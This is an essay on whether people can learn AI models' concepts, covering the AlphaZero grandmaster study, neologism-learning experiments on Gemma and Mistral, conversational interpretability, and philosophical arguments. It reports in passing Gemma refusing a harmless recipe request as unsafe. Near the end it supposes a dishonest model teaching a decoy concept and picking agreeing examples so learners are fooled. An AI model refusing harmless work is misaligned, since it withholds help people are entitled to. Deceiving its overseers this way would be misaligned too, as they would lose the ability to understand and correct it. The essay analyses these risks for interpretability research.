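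The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although the team had used this kind of comparison for the student networks. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but think the second is less likely for top players because they already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. They call the study a proof of concept.

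It is also hard to know whether the players learned AlphaZero's concept or something close to it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to that square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

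On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. But Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear what the concept's puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmaster may have learned a simpler rule, such as looking for quiet moves that provoke a weakness, which happens to give the same answer in some of the puzzles. In a stricter test, the player would sort a mix of positions where the concept is active and similar ones where it isn't.

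The concepts may not have been very foreign either. The team describes many of them as known chess ideas, combined or applied in ways that break the usual human principles. Grandmasters already know those ideas, but experts in another field might not know the ideas behind a machine's concepts. Still, the study is more direct evidence about what people can learn than the fall in probe accuracy that Lomasov and colleagues found in the later layers of another chess model.

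### Why new words might help

Schut's team taught with examples partly to avoid putting the concepts into words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words would make machine concepts easier to discuss and use. A good word must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be needed, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little.

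They think interpretability has the same problem. A full account of a network's calculations is too detailed, just as a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system hasn't been enough to explain the worm. Testing only a model's behaviour is too coarse. A word for a concept that recurs in many situations would be somewhere in between, and people could combine it with other words, as they combine "house" with "boat". A new word would also remind researchers not to assume that a model's version of a concept matches theirs.

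Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't explain it. They suggest choosing concepts just beyond what a learner already understands, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

They also tried to learn one concept from a model. They had the language model Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a new word on the contrast between the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, saying a recipe might be unsafe. Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma scored its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 for the "good" requests and 3.2 for the "not good" ones. The contrast gives some idea of what Gemma rewards, though ordinary English can easily describe a preference for effusive answers over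 refusals.

### Training one word in a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this method in more depth in a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one new token to Gemma-3-4B and froze the rest of the model. The token started with the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) of a neutral word such as "single". They then added "Give me a ~ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new token in place of "~", and adjusted the token's embedding until the model favoured answers that showed the concept over its usual answers.

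The model is unchanged unless the new word appears. Even then, the model can only use abilities it already had, so it makes sense to ask it what the word means.

The team scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training answers:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for a "single-sentence" word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average to about 2 sentences.

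They then asked Gemma to describe each new word, and checked the descriptions with what they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replace the new word in the prompt with its description and measure the behaviour again. A good description should have much the same effect as the word.

| Concept | Trained word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
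| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The 83% is impressive, but Gemma didn't produce the long descriptions alone. It answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised the answers. The questionnaire also asked Gemma for an answer of the kind the word refers to, so its replies could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", and that Gemini may have detected how often Gemma used the word.

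A description can also pass the test without having the same meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction for the model to reply with things like randomly chosen words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but so is a fluent paragraph with a false date, and a score for wrongness doesn't distinguish them.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers chose all seven concepts, and each can be described in ordinary English. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared trained words with plain instructions on another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the word. So a new word may add little when people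 can already say what they want.

When asked about the child-friendly word, Mistral also invented others, including "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues think these may have been failed attempts to produce the new word itself.

Hewitt, Tafjord and their colleagues came closer to a machine concept when they trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People could not easily judge this by reading. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the experiment taught the concept to Gemma, not to people. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) lists later uses, such as steering models and giving them skills that can be combined, which also involve teaching words to models.

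To teach people an unfamiliar concept this way, researchers could start with an activation pattern they can't interpret. They would train a word on answers where the pattern is strong and answers where it is weak, ask the model to describe the word, and test the description on both the model and people. If the description worked for the model but not for people, the researchers would have a clue to the concept but wouldn't yet understand it.

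### A "lack" answer

Something like this has happened with a familiar concept. In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma to give single-sentence answers in response to a particular word, then asked it for synonyms of that word. One of its suggestions was "lack", which seemed to be a mistake, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word had a similar effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

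The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on the model. Not every odd request works, as "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for single-sentence answers, closed none of the gap. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's account of the work, "lack" captured the terse tone of the trained word better than an explicit request for a single sentence. Hewitt admits that nobody yet knows when models can describe learned words.

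The "lack" example shows that a model can use an English word in a way people don't expect, so its explanations may not mean what a reader thinks they mean. It doesn't show that the model has a foreign concept, because brevity is familiar, and in hindsight we can guess why a word for absence would make a model leave things out.

### Learning from a model that teaches

Descriptions and examples are one-way, whereas in a conversation a learner could also ask questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should work out what a person knows and is confused about, then use this to explain itself. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with positional play, the program could introduce a new concept through puzzles at the right level, answer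 questions and correct misunderstandings.

This is a proposal with hypothetical examples, not an experiment. There is some evidence that AI can help teach ordinary material. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils helped by an AI tutor under human supervision got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by human tutors alone. The interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so there may have been no benefit. The supervisors also knew the subject and could correct the AI, which nobody could do if only the AI understood the concept.

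Kim and colleagues suggest testing learners by asking them to predict when the concept applies to new examples and comparing their predictions with the model's. Where researchers can't read the right answer from the model, they could measure whether the learner gets better at a task, such as winning chess games.

Even an honest model may be bad at teaching people its concepts. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who is fluent but can't explain the grammar. They hope that a learner's questions would help both the learner and the model work out what the model is doing.

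Proponents of learning through conversation concede that it may be the wrong tool if the model is dishonest, and that methods that look inside the model directly may be better for high-stakes uses. Suppose a model were hiding one of its concepts. It could teach a harmless concept that usually gives the same answers, and use only examples where the two agree, both in the lesson and in the quiz. The learner would get full marks but still be wrong about the model. To prevent this, researchers would have to choose the test cases themselves and read the correct answers from the model's activations, which they could do only if they had already found the concept by some other method.

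Kim and colleagues also suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A dishonest model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that researchers could see. This might expose some lies, but honest models would probably contradict the evidence too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described a method it hadn't used, with no apparent reason to deceive anyone. Researchers who found a contradiction would know to distrust the explanation, but not why it was wrong.

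### Could some concepts stay out of reach?

The cardinality argument doesn't apply to trained models, so the difficult case is a concept that people could describe only in a text too long for anyone to read. Philosophers have disagreed about related questions for decades.

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to speak of a set of concepts that we could never translate into our own language. To call something a conceptual scheme, we would have to think of it as a language in which many sentences are true, and he thought we can't make sense of truth in a language without the idea of translation. He also denied that partial failures of translation would reveal different concepts. In his view, we can interpret other people only by assuming that they agree with us about most things, and when they seem to disagree, we can't clearly separate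 a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

On Davidson's view, a concept that people can express only with a very long description is hard to translate but not untranslatable, because the description is a translation. It is unclear whether his argument rules out untranslatable concepts in an AI, because researchers can find a pattern in a model's activations and show that the model uses it before they can translate it. Davidson tied concepts to language and belief, so he might have denied that the pattern was a concept. But if a concept is a distinction that a system reliably tracks and uses, his argument doesn't rule out concepts that people can't understand.

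Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be closed to some concepts because its ways of forming concepts can't reach them. A monkey presumably can't learn what an electron is, and McGinn thought people are in a similar position with whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. If he is right, someone could read a complete description of a concept and still be unable to form it. But the length of a description wouldn't by itself show that the concept is closed to us, since the reader might only need more time. McGinn's view doesn't give us a practical way to tell a concept that is closed to us from one we haven't learned yet.

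Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, think that people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. On this view, a long description is only a practical obstacle, because any computation can be broken into simple steps. That obstacle could still be enormous, since reading ten billion words at 250 words a minute would take 76 years without stopping.

New words could shorten the description. If each new word stood for ten words from the level below, one word at the tenth level would stand for ten billion of the original ones. But people would have to learn all the definitions, which could number as few as ten if the same parts recurred throughout, or more than a billion if no part ever recurred. So whether people could learn the concept would depend more on how much repeated structure it had than on the length of its description.

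People can also learn a concept without any description. We recognise a friend's face but would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. The grandmasters likewise learned from positions and moves, without a definition. People may generalise from examples differently from the machine, so they would need testing on new cases, especially ones where a simpler human concept would give a different answer.
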